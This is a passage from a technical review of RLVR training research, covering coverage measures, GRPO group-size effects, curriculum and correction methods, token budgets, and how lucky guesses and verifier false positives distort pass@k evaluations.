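Earlier papers by some of the same researchers summarize coverage in a single coefficient and relate it to the resources that learning requires. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) use the reweighted optimum as the target and take the largest ratio of the target's probability to the model's over all questions and responses. In the earlier example with β = 9.21 and a success probability of 0.0001, the optimum makes each correct completion about 5,000 times more likely,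 so the coefficient is about 5,000.

They study algorithms that can learn about a model only by sampling from it. In their hardest case, a single hidden response earns the reward. An algorithm can sample from the base model until that response appears, which takes about as many draws as the coefficient. It can instead search through the possible settings of the model's parameters, which takes a number of steps exponential in the number of parameters. Given enough parameters, any algorithm that scores fewer than an eighth of all possible responses needs a number of samples at least of the order of the coefficient, up to a cap set by the penalty.

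The bound applies to the number of samples, not the number of verifier calls. Foster and colleagues cite XPO, an algorithm designed to explore unfamiliar responses, whose number of verifier calls does not depend on coverage. But they also prove that no algorithm that explores only by changing how the model is trained, as XPO does, can need so few verifier calls and still run in polynomial time, even when the base model has good coverage. Their theorems concern simplified models in which training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features, so they are at most a guide to RLVR on a full network.

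Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study training without any verifier, where the model's own confidence serves as the reward and the goal is to produce its single most likely response more often. Their coefficient is the average over questions of

1 / q(most likely response)

This has the same form as 1/s, with "most likely" in place of "correct". They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs grows almost in proportion to the coefficient. A simple method that samples many responses, keeps the most likely one and trains on it comes close to this limit.

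An average of this kind can misrepresent a mixed benchmark. If half the questions have a probability of 0.1 and the other half have a probability of 0.0001, the coefficient is 5,005, although ten draws are usually enough for the first half. Huang and colleagues show that a method can beat their lower bound by adjusting the number of draws to each question. The coverage profile separates the two groups, with 50% of the questions uncovered for any N between 11 and 10,000.

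### The graph-reasoning experiment

Chen and colleagues tested whether coverage predicts pass@N better than KL divergence does, using a task where they knew the target distribution exactly. A small transformer had to find a path from a start node to an end node through eight intermediate layers of four numbered nodes each. Six of the layers had only one node that led onward, and the other two had one even-numbered and one odd-numbered node that did, so every graph had four valid paths.

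The target always picked one of the four by a rule. In 90% of graphs it chose the node whose number had the same parity as the layer's number, and in the other 10% it chose the opposite. A calculation over half the nodes in the graph determined which rule applied, and this calculation was too hard for the model to learn. They trained the model for 200,000 steps on an even mixture of these two types and a third type in which the target chose a valid path at random. They then fine-tuned it for 50,000 steps on the 90/10 mixture and compared checkpoints.

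During fine-tuning the KL divergence fell steadily, but coverage improved at first and then got worse. Coverage predicted pass@N about as well as KL divergence did at small N, and better at large N. Chen and colleagues explain that coverage was best around the middle of training, when the model handled both types of graph equally well. Later training reduced the KL divergence further by favouring the common type at the expense of the rare one.

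To see how this can happen in a simplified case, suppose the model can't distinguish the types and always assigns probability a to the path given by the common rule and 1 − a to the path given by the rare rule.

| Measure | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Share uncovered at N = 4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| pass@8 | 0.996 | 0.957 |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 halves the KL divergence and improves pass@1, but it makes coverage and pass@8 worse.

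Coverage had an advantage in this experiment. Since the target gives only one path per graph, each ratio is 1 divided by the model's success probability. Chen and colleagues compared pass@N with the profile at N/2, which is then the share of graphs with a success probability of 2/N or less. Pass@N is calculated from the same success probabilities, so the two were bound to agree fairly well. More surprisingly, KL divergence and pass@N can move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues designed the task to produce this conflict, so it cannot show how common the conflict is in large models, though they cite similar observations by Feng Chen and colleagues.

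### Long responses

A ratio avoids the length problem when the target and the base model differ at only a few tokens. Suppose the target assigns probability 0.8 to each of three tokens, the base model assigns 0.005 to each, and both assign the same probability to every other token. The ratio is 160³, or about 4.1 million, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000, because the other probabilities cancel. A fixed cutoff on probability would exclude the longer response under both models.

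Small differences in log-probability add up over many tokens. If the target's log-probability is higher by an average of 0.001 per token, the ratio for a 10,000-token response is about 22,000. If the average difference is 0.01, the ratio is about 10⁴³. The target also has to spread its probability over many responses, because if it always gives one particular long response, the ratio is 1/q(y) and the length problem returns in full. Huang and colleagues' coefficient has this weakness because its target is a single response, and they note that it grows exponentially with length in the worst case. Their appendix relaxes the goal to responses that are nearly the most likely.

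Chen and colleagues ran a second graph experiment with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In about 5% of the graphs, half of these layers had two usable nodes, and the model could not learn the rule for choosing between them. After training, the KL divergence was proportional to the number of layers, but the coverage profile did not depend on that number.

If the model guesses at each fork in those graphs, the ratios for the three sizes are 2⁴, 2⁸ and 2¹², or 16, 256 and 4,096. The graphs' contribution to the KL divergence triples from 0.14 at the smallest size to 0.42 at the largest. At N = 10, the uncovered share from these graphs is 5% at every size, because all three ratios exceed 10. At N = 1,000, it is zero for the two smaller sizes and still 5% for the largest. Coverage can therefore also depend on length if N is in the range where longer problems become harder to solve by sampling.

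For reasoning tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of final answers instead of whole responses. The answer-level profile at 2N is at most twice the response-level profile at N. Chen and colleagues state a slightly stronger bound, that the answer-level profile is never higher than the response-level one at the same N, but this is not always true. Suppose a target reaches the only correct answer by two derivations with probability 0.5 each, and the base model produces the first with probability 0.06 and practically never produces the second. At N = 10, the first derivation is covered, with a ratio of 8.3, and the second is not, so half the target is uncovered at the response level. At the answer level, the ratio is 1/0.06, or 16.7, so all of the target is uncovered.

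### The verdict depends on the target

The price of this definition is that the same base model can pass against one target and fail against another. Take the earlier counting problem, which the base model solves by listing cases with probability 0.2 and starts to solve by algebra about once in eight million attempts. The trained model uses algebra in 51% of its attempts and lists cases successfully in 30%. If the two models write out each method in the same way, the results at N = 100 are as follows:

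| Target | Ratios | Share uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's correct responses | 5 | 0% |
| Trained model's correct responses | 1.9 for listing, 5 million for algebra | 63% |
| A solver that always uses algebra | 8 million | 100% |

Unlike a count of solved questions, the second target reveals the new method, and nobody has to sort responses by method. But it would also reveal a change of style. If training taught a model to open every response with a phrase that the base model uses once in a million attempts, the whole target would be uncovered at N = 100, even if the model had learned nothing else. Comparing final answers instead avoids this problem but also misses the new method.

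Chen and colleagues prove a rule for moving from one target to another. If D is a second target, then for any N and M of at least 2

Cov_N(T ‖ q) ≤ M × Cov_{N/M}(D ‖ q) + Cov_M(T ‖ D)

Suppose 10% of the responses in the training data D are correct, and T is D conditioned on being correct. T then gives each correct response 10 times the probability that D does. If the model misses 1% of the data at N/10, it misses at most 10% of the correct responses at N. If only one response in 10,000 were correct, the multiplier would be 10,000, and the rule would give no useful bound unless the model missed less than 0.01% of the data. Good coverage of ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a model covers rare, high-quality solutions.

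The choice of target also determines whether the profile can be measured. Chen and colleagues point out that the profile can't be estimated in general, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the training data. They propose choosing between checkpoints with a tournament that compares every pair on sample data. The tournament finds each checkpoint's largest uncovered share against any rival, then picks the checkpoint for which this share is smallest. In the first graph experiment, this method picked better checkpoints for pass@N than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

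The difficulty disappears when the target is a trained model and both models' weights are available. A researcher can draw responses from the trained model, compute each one's probability under both models, and find the share of responses whose ratio is at least N. A thousand independent responses estimate this share to within about three percentage points. Each response has equal weight, so a few extreme ratios cannot distort the result as they can in importance sampling.

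## What a training run can reach

To test whether a base model can solve a problem, an evaluator may draw 8,192 completions from it. A training run usually draws a few completions per problem and then updates the weights, so it can miss a solution that the evaluator would find. But each update changes the model that generates the next completions, so a run can also reach solutions that the evaluator would never see in samples from the base model.

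### One update from a group of completions

GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, draws a group of completions for each question and compares them with each other. A completion's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

The update makes completions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one of 16 completions passes, the mean score is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the success has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. If none passes, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group.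 Some other algorithms penalize such failures, but making 16 wrong completions less likely doesn't indicate which completions are correct.

With a success probability of 0.0001, a group of 16 completions has about a 0.16% chance of containing a success. If the probability stays the same, the chance rises to 1.6% over ten visits to the question and to about 80% over 1,000. An evaluator who samples 8,192 completions has a 56% chance of seeing a success. For a training run to have a 95% chance of a success within ten visits, the success probability has to be at least 0.019, about 50 times the 0.00037 that the evaluator needs for the same chance.

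However, a run trains on many questions at once. If 10,000 questions each have a success probability of 0.0001 per attempt, a single pass with groups of 16 produces 16 successes on average. The model can learn from those successes even though nearly all attempts fail.

### Easier questions change the odds on harder ones

The 80% figure is for a success probability that stays at 0.0001 until the first success. In practice the probability changes, because training on other questions changes the same weights. Suppose this doubles the question's success probability every 100 visits. The chance of at least one success in 500 visits is then 99%, compared with 55% if the probability stays fixed. In the earlier toy model with one weight, training only on the easier question raises the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 on the harder question from 0.2% to 25%.

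Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, looked for this kind of transfer in models whose training data they controlled completely. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 operations. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. A completion counted as correct only if every intermediate step and the final answer were right, which largely excludes lucky guesses.

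On problems with 2–10 operations, GRPO improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Problems with 11–14 operations were at the model's "edge of competence", where the base model still solved some within 128 attempts. Training on these raised pass@128 on that range and on problems with 15–20 operations. The run never trained on the 15–20 range, and the base model's pass@128 there was near zero. The largest gain was 42%. Gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the pre-training range.

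This is fairly direct evidence that the reachable set changes during training. A model that fails a single question 128 times could still have a success probability of 0.023 on it, but a near-zero score on a whole test set means that the success probability was well below one in 128 for most questions.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pre-training data came from a new setting, such as problems about schools instead of zoos. Pre-training covered problems of all lengths in the familiar setting, but only two-operation problems in the new one. GRPO then trained on both settings equally. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, GRPO failed to transfer the model's skills to it. With 1%, the trained model succeeded even on 20-operation problems. All these base models had the same exact support, so the difference came from how much probability they gave to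 the basic steps.

A more detailed reward can also give a signal when no completion is fully correct. Zhang and colleagues tried a reward with a weight of 0.2 on the final answer and 0.8 on the share of correct steps. Two failed completions with ten and six correct steps out of 12 then score 0.67 and 0.40, so GRPO can give the better one a higher advantage. Adding step checks raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15–20 operations. A stricter reward given only for completely correct reasoning also helped, so the extra signal on failures can't be the whole explanation.

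These results come from small models on artificial problems. Zhang and colleagues cite other work with a similar result, including a study by Yuan and colleagues in which trained models handled new combinations of functions that the base model could not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that findings about RLVR conflict because studies tested it at different levels of difficulty.

### When the model does not find a solution

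Cai and colleagues looked for questions that would produce zero-advantage groups. They drew 256 completions for each training question with each of three random seeds, and sorted the questions by how many attempts the first success took. They picked ten questions that took between 33 and 256 attempts and ten that remained unsolved after 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to these 20 questions, then ran GRPO on a wider set. They ran this cycle three times.

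Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each question once per model, the base models left 538 unsolved after 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. Sampling noise alone can't explain the difference between 226 gains and 38 losses.

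The exact counts are less certain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported pass@256 percentages imply 53 unsolved questions at the start, but the count given is 86. The comparison between the base model, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum also doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of GRPO. It shows that a small amount of outside help can move the boundary, but not that RLVR can move it alone.

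### One threshold for finding and another for learning

Outside help can be much shorter than a full solution. In *MINTRL*, by Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one that wrote *The Coverage Principle*), a second model reviews a completion while the model in training writes it. When the reviewer finds a faulty step, it cuts the text there, writes a correction of at most 64 tokens and lets the model in training continue. That model writes most of the finished completion, but might hardly ever have produced it unaided.

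To explain why this works, Chen and colleagues take the set of correct completions with probability above a threshold ε, and they use two such thresholds. Sampling with a finite budget can find completions above ε_inf, and training can learn from completions above a lower threshold, ε_train. If the model gives every token of an ideal solution a probability of at least ν, correcting N tokens can expose completions up to (1/ν)ᴺ times less probable than ε_inf. With ν = 0.01 and two corrected tokens, that is a factor of 10,000. If ε_inf is 10⁻⁴, the theorem's guarantee that training can learn from these completions holds only if ε_train is 10⁻⁸ or lower.

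The paper assumes that ε_train is below ε_inf and calls this reasonable because other studies have successfully trained models on out-of-date completions. Its experiments do not measure either threshold.

The ordering is plausible when something other than the model supplies the completion. Ordinary RLVR trains only on completions the model samples itself, so it cannot use one that falls between the two thresholds. The order can reverse if ε_inf describes an evaluator's budget. With a success probability of 0.0003, an evaluator drawing 8,192 completions has a 91% chance of finding a solution, while a training run that samples 16 completions on each of ten visits to the question has a 4.7% chance.

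Both thresholds also apply to whole completions, and almost nothing a reasoning model writes has a probability above ε_inf. A lemma in the paper counts only rewards from completions above ε_inf, so it would imply that training receives no reward even on questions the model usually solves. Applying ε_inf to the model's probability of solving the question would fix this, but the same change wouldn't work for ε_train, which is meant to describe whether the model can learn from one particular text.

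Even for a single text, ε_train depends on the training objective. MInTRL's objective is to multiply the probability of a successful completion by a set factor. If a corrected token starts at one in a million, even a large factor may leave it very improbable. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which treats each corrected token as if it had started from a fixed, higher probability, making the target increase much larger. With Qwen3-1.7B, the average score on three mathematics benchmarks was 29.6% for the first version and 35.5% for the second, compared with 17.7% for GRPO and 7.4% for the base model. When a stronger base model was given extra information and used as its own reviewer, the first version did better, by 52.3% to 48.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model already gave many of the corrections a reasonable probability.

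The best evidence for some limit on learning comes from varying the share of corrected tokens. Performance peaked when corrections made up about 2–4% of the tokens, and too many corrections gave worse results than none. This fits the idea that completions can be too unlike the model's own for it to learn from them. But the drop may also come from the reviewer's mistakes, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge and which increase with the number of corrections.

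### Group size and the loss of rare solutions

Being able to sample a rare solution does not guarantee that training will keep it. Suppose a question has success probability μ, of which a rare method contributes τ. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of N completions contains both passes and failures, and so changes the model, but no example of the rare method:

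(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that no completion uses the rare method. The other two remove the groups in which everything passes or everything fails. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the results are:

| Group size | Chance that the rare method appears | Chance of an update without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 48% |
| 8 | 15% | 84% |
| 32 | 48% | 52% |
| 128 | 92% | 8% |

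Small groups often produce no update at all, and large ones usually include the rare method. Groups of intermediate size carry the highest risk.

An update that misses a rare solution can make it less probable even while overall success improves. Take a common correct answer with probability 0.40, a rare correct one with 0.05 and a wrong one with 0.55, and suppose the group contains only the first and the last. In the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues use, the score of answer i changes by

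Δzᵢ = (η/N) × pᵢ × (Rᵢ − S)

where η is the learning rate, R is 1 for a sampled correct answer and 0 otherwise, and S is the total probability of the correct answers in the sample, here 0.40. With η/N = 1, the common answer rises to 0.51 and the rare one falls to 0.049. Total success goes from 0.45 to 0.56. The loss per update is small, but a run makes many updates.

Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO at five group sizes. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

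| Group size | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |

The trained model solves more problems within 256 attempts than the base model when trained with groups of two, but fewer with groups of eight. Someone who tested only one of these group sizes could conclude that RLVR expands the base model's reach or that it shrinks it, depending on the size. Correct completions that were rare under the base model also lost the most probability at a group size of eight.

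The pattern resembles the formula's, but Plyusov and colleagues do not claim that the formula predicts which group size will be worst. They explain the results for small groups by noting that such groups seldom update the model. This explanation is also incomplete, because pass@1 still more than tripled with groups of two, reaching nearly the same level as with groups of eight.

A model can lose correct solutions during training even when they don't compete with other solutions to the same question. In a maze test where each maze had exactly one correct sequence of moves, pass@k at large k still fell during GRPO training. The model stopped solving some mazes within k samples, presumably because updates on other mazes changed its behaviour on these.

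The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies each group's advantages by (1 − share correct)^γ. With γ = 0.5 and a group of eight completions, the weight is 0.94 if one passes and 0.35 if seven do, so questions the model already solves have less influence. On Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, this raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the level ordinary GRPO reached with groups of 32. The weight has no effect on a group with no correct completions, because that group's advantages are already zero.

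### The length limit

The token limit on completions also affects whether training produces any correct solutions. In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) define the relative budget ξ as the token limit divided by the average number of tokens the base model needs to reach a correct solution. They prove that the number of samples needed for reliable improvement grows without bound as ξ approaches zero. That number is lowest when ξ is around 1 and rises again when the limit is generous, because the model then has less room to improve.

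In one version of the theory, a solution requires K separate insights that arrive randomly at a constant rate, so the number of tokens needed follows a gamma distribution. The table applies this version with K = 5 to a pass-or-fail reward and groups of 16.

| Relative budget ξ | Success probability | Chance of a group with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00017 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.0037 | 6% |
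| 0.5 | 0.11 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.56 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 38% |

The same model could therefore have a success probability of 0.56 or 0.00017 on the same question, depending only on the length limit. Wachi and colleagues trained two models with GRPO under different limits. Accuracy was negligible at low ξ, rose sharply near ξ = 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5.

A short token limit may have affected the curriculum study. One of its base models, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, solved only 10% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Wu and colleagues tested solved 80%, though with 8,192 attempts. If the larger model was running out of tokens, some of its later gains could come from learning to finish within the limit.

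The theory does not cover the questions most in dispute. It requires a finite average time to a correct solution, which excludes any question where a completion might never reach one. It also uses a reward that is higher for earlier solutions, and Wachi and colleagues leave the ordinary pass-or-fail reward as an open problem.

### Whether success rewards the right steps

A run can include many successes and still fail to learn the method that produces them reliably. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a simplified model that builds each solution in S steps, choosing at each step from operations it can already perform. For each operation, they calculate the task-advantage ratio, which is the chance of passing the verifier if the model chooses that operation, divided by the chance if it doesn't. The average update favours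 an operation exactly when this ratio is above 1.

Suppose the correct operation at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, and all other operations have ratios below 1. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed grows roughly with S² and with 1/p₀², where p₀ is the lowest starting probability of a correct operation or the tolerated failure rate, whichever is lower. Reducing p₀ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the bound at least 100 times larger.

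This count excludes the attempts needed to find each success, because the training procedure keeps sampling until it has one. If a completion has ten steps, each correct with probability p₀ = 0.1, and any wrong step causes failure, it succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts. If each wrong step instead halves the chance of passing, the success probability is 0.55¹⁰, or about one in 400. The bound on the number of updates is lower in the first case, because every correct step is necessary for success, but only the second case is feasible in practice.

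Frequent success doesn't guarantee fast learning either. In one of their examples, the model must learn which of d bits to multiply together, and the verifier checks only the resulting bit. Any wrong selection passes half the time, so an untrained model succeeds on about 50% of attempts. But choosing correctly at one step helps only if all the other choices are right too, so the advantage α is 1/2ᵈ⁻¹, or about one in 524,000 for 20 bits. Learning can therefore take time exponential in d.

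Training can also make a model stop solving a question that the base model sometimes solved. In another example, the prompt is the digit 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The verifier accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, but "2, 2" only after the prompt 1. Always writing 1 would therefore pass every time. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training ends with the model always writing 1 if it initially writes 1 with a probability above one third, and otherwise ends with it always writing 2, which passes half the time.

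Suppose the initial probability of 1 is 0.3. The base model then solves prompt 2 in 9% of attempts, but after training it never does. This happens because most successes come from the easier prompt. Only 27% of all passing completions begin with 1, which is less than the model's current 30%, so learning from them makes 1 less likely.

The one-third threshold assumes that the run pools all passing completions, so the prompt with fewer successes has less influence. The training procedure described in the paper resamples each prompt until a completion passes, which would give a different result. Half the passing completions would come from the prompt 2, and all of those would be "1, 1". In total, 58% would begin with 1, and training would move towards the correct method. In this example, the final model depends on how many attempts the run allows for the prompt it rarely solves.

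## When a correct answer in a large sample is not evidence of ability

Drawing more completions makes rare solutions easier to detect, but it also makes it more likely that the model will guess the answer or that the verifier will accept a wrong one. A larger sample is a better test only as long as real solutions are more common than lucky guesses and verifier errors.

### Guessing among 1,000 answers

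The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that ignores the problem and picks one of these 1,000 numbers at random succeeds with probability 0.001 per attempt, which gives the following results:

| Attempts per question | Chance of at least one success | Expected score on 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 256 | 23% | 6.8 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 19.2 |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | 29.99 |

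With 8,192 attempts per problem, a program with no mathematical ability that guessed at random would appear to have almost every AIME problem in its support. A threshold on success probability excludes guessing only if it is above the guessing rate, which is 0.001 for AIME. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ is a tenth of that rate. Even 0.00037, the 95% upper bound that Wu and colleagues calculate for a question with 8,192 failures, is too low. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls a question out of reach if the base model has at most a 40% chance of solving it in 256 attempts. That cutoff corresponds to a success probability of about 0.002 per attempt, only twice the guessing rate for AIME.

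Large samples are still useful if the evaluator counts successes instead of looking for just one. In 8,192 attempts, the random program gets 8.2 right on average, so a single success is fewer than it would usually get. It gets 14 or more right about 4% of the time, so 14 successes on a question picked in advance are reasonable evidence against uniform guessing.

Some tasks have far fewer possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a base model on probability questions whose correct answers took only 30 different values. They attribute the model's pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts to this small answer set. Someone guessing uniformly among the 30 values would have a 95% chance of answering a given question correctly within 89 attempts.

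### Measuring how often a model guesses correctly

Real models do not guess uniformly. DeepSeek-1.5B failed all 8,192 attempts on 6 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, whereas the random program would fail all 8,192 on about one problem in 3,600. A model that misreads a problem can keep returning the same few wrong answers. On AIME 2024, the entropy of DeepSeek-1.5B's final answers over 32 attempts was 2.15, about the same as if it had chosen among eight or nine equally likely answers. The random program's 32 answers would almost all be different, giving an entropy of about 3.4.

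A model can also guess much better than the random program. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gives the general rule that, on tasks requiring an exact answer, a model that draws its guess from a distribution Q succeeds with the probability that Q assigns to the correct answer. If a model can tell only that an AIME answer is an even two-digit number and guesses uniformly among the 45 candidates, it succeeds in 2.2% of attempts. It has a 99.7% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts without solving the problem.

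The usual correction for guessing does not allow for this. It assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses uniformly, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) does for multiple-choice tests. If c is the chance of a correct guess and a is the accuracy, the share of questions that the model knows is

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

If a model scores 55% on four-option questions, the formula implies that it can answer 40% of them without guessing and that it guessed the rest of its correct answers. For a pass@1024 of 80% on AIME, the chance c of guessing the correct answer at least once in 1024 samples is 0.64, and the share K of problems the model can solve without guessing is 44%. For DeepSeek-1.5B's pass@8192 of 80%, the formula gives a large negative K, because the model's guesses on the problems it failed were much worse than uniform.

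It is better to measure the guessing rate than to assume it. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) did this for Vietnamese school exams in which some questions ask for four true-or-false judgments. On 18 exams, submitting the same four judgments for every such question scored higher than guessing each judgment independently, because true and false answers were not equally common.

An evaluator could build a similar baseline for a language model in two ways:

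- **Use the answers to other questions.** If a model answers "12" in 2% of its attempts at problems with other answers, its baseline on a problem whose answer is 12 is about 2%. For a problem whose answer is 733, the baseline might be one in 100,000.
- **Remove a fact that the problem needs.** The evaluator deletes, say, one length from a geometry problem and samples again. If the original answer still appears just as often, the model was not deriving it from the full problem. It may have been guessing from the problem's general form, or remembering the answer from training.

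Neither method gives a perfect baseline, since a model may behave differently on a damaged problem. But both would show whether a few successes in thousands of attempts are more than the model would get by accident.

#### Lost guesses can look like lost abilities

RLVR usually concentrates a model's answers, so it can remove lucky guesses as well as real solutions. Suppose neither the base model nor the trained model can solve an AIME problem. The base model's guesses are varied and hit the correct number with probability 0.001, while the trained model usually repeats one wrong answer and hits the correct number with probability 0.00001. With 8,192 attempts, the base model will almost certainly hit the correct number at least once, and the trained model has an 8% chance of doing so. The comparison will probably count this difference as shrinkage.

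Lucky guesses may explain some of the shrinkage that Wu and colleagues report. Their LiveBench reasoning set combines a spatial task with a logic puzzle that asks for three yes-or-no answers, so a uniform guess at the puzzle is right one time in eight. With 2,048 attempts per question, the base model solved all 100 questions and ProRL solved 94. Any logic puzzles among the six that ProRL missed would be weak evidence of lost ability, but the published counts combine the two tasks.

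Wu and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on lucky answers. They measured each model's perplexity on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is 1 for a text that a model predicts perfectly and higher for less expected texts. On the AIME 2024 problems that ProRL lost, the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 1.24 under the base model to 1.39 under ProRL. But it also rose, from 1.82 to 2.20, on problems that neither model solved, so the increase doesn't show which losses involved a real method. On the OlympiadBench problems that ProRL gained, perplexity fell from 1.41 to 1.28, which is evidence that those gains were more than luck.

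### When the verifier accepts a wrong answer

A verifier that accepts a small fraction f of wrong responses has the same effect as guessing. If a model never solves a question, it still passes at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ:

| False acceptance rate, f | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 9.7% | 56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 1.0% | 7.9% |
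| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.8% |

Wu and colleagues warn that even rare false acceptances can affect their results. ProRL was marked correct on 5 of the 136 mathematics questions that the base model had failed 8,192 times each. If ProRL could not solve any of the 136, a false acceptance rate of about one in 220,000 answers would still produce five such questions on average.

More sampling does not help, because it adds real and false successes in the same proportion. If the model's true success probability is s, the share of accepted responses that are correct is

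s / (s + (1 − s) f)

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 0.1% of wrong ones. If a model answers correctly half the time, 99.9% of the accepted answers are correct, but if it answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts, only 9% are. False acceptances therefore matter most when successes are rare, and claims about a base model's support depend on rare successes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that a verifier's false positives limit the accuracy of repeated sampling, however many samples are drawn. When the paper penalized false positives, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

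A single average for f can be misleading, because errors tend to cluster on particular questions. If a programming task's tests omit an important case, they will accept every program that fails only on that case. When a question has only one or two passing completions, reading them takes little time, and Yang Yue's group checked some of their base models' rare successes by hand.

### Requiring correct reasoning as well

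In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k gives base models too much credit for lucky answers. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a completion only if the answer is correct and a second language model approves the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer. The calculation is otherwise the same as for pass@k.

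If 4 of 1,024 completions have the correct answer and the judge approves one of those 4, Pass@256 is 0.68 and CoT-Pass@256 is 0.25.

Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to check each solution three times for calculation errors, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps. They report results under three rules, which require the model to approve a solution at least once, in a majority of the checks, or all three times.

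One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, which other researchers had trained from it. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with or overtook the trained model as K grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers.

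Some of the base model's correct answers rest on very poor reasoning. Its solution to a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola treated the rhombus as a square and misplaced the intersection of the diagonals, but still reached the correct answer, 480. Its solution to a problem about a tetrahedron used incorrect formulas, skipped the calculation and gave the correct answer, 104, which looks more like memorization than a random guess. Both problems come from AIME 2024. AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because it appeared after the base model's training data ended.

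Wen and colleagues also argue that RLVR should improve reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answer. If sound reasoning leads to the correct answer more often than flawed reasoning, GRPO gives sound reasoning a higher advantage on average. Suppose 20% of completions reason soundly and 90% of these pass, while 10% of the others pass. The average advantage is then 1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. But any completion that passes gets an advantage of 1.69, even if its reasoning is flawed. When they repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but even then the judge found flaws in a substantial share of correct answers.

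#### Whether the judge checks the reasoning

CoT-Pass@K makes lucky successes less common but doesn't eliminate them. If a model guesses an AIME answer with probability 0.001 and the judge approves 10% of flawed solutions, the model has a 9.7% chance of at least one false success in 1,024 attempts and a 56% chance in 8,192. Requiring three approvals would cut the 10% to 0.1% only if the judge's errors were independent, and a judge that misses a mistake once is likely to miss it again in the same text.

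In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested how well judges detect errors. They took 720 correct solutions from newer Qwen models and made four altered copies of each. One copy had a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning and another lacked the last quarter of the reasoning, but both kept the correct final answer. The third had a wrong final answer, and the fourth had the same wrong answer throughout.

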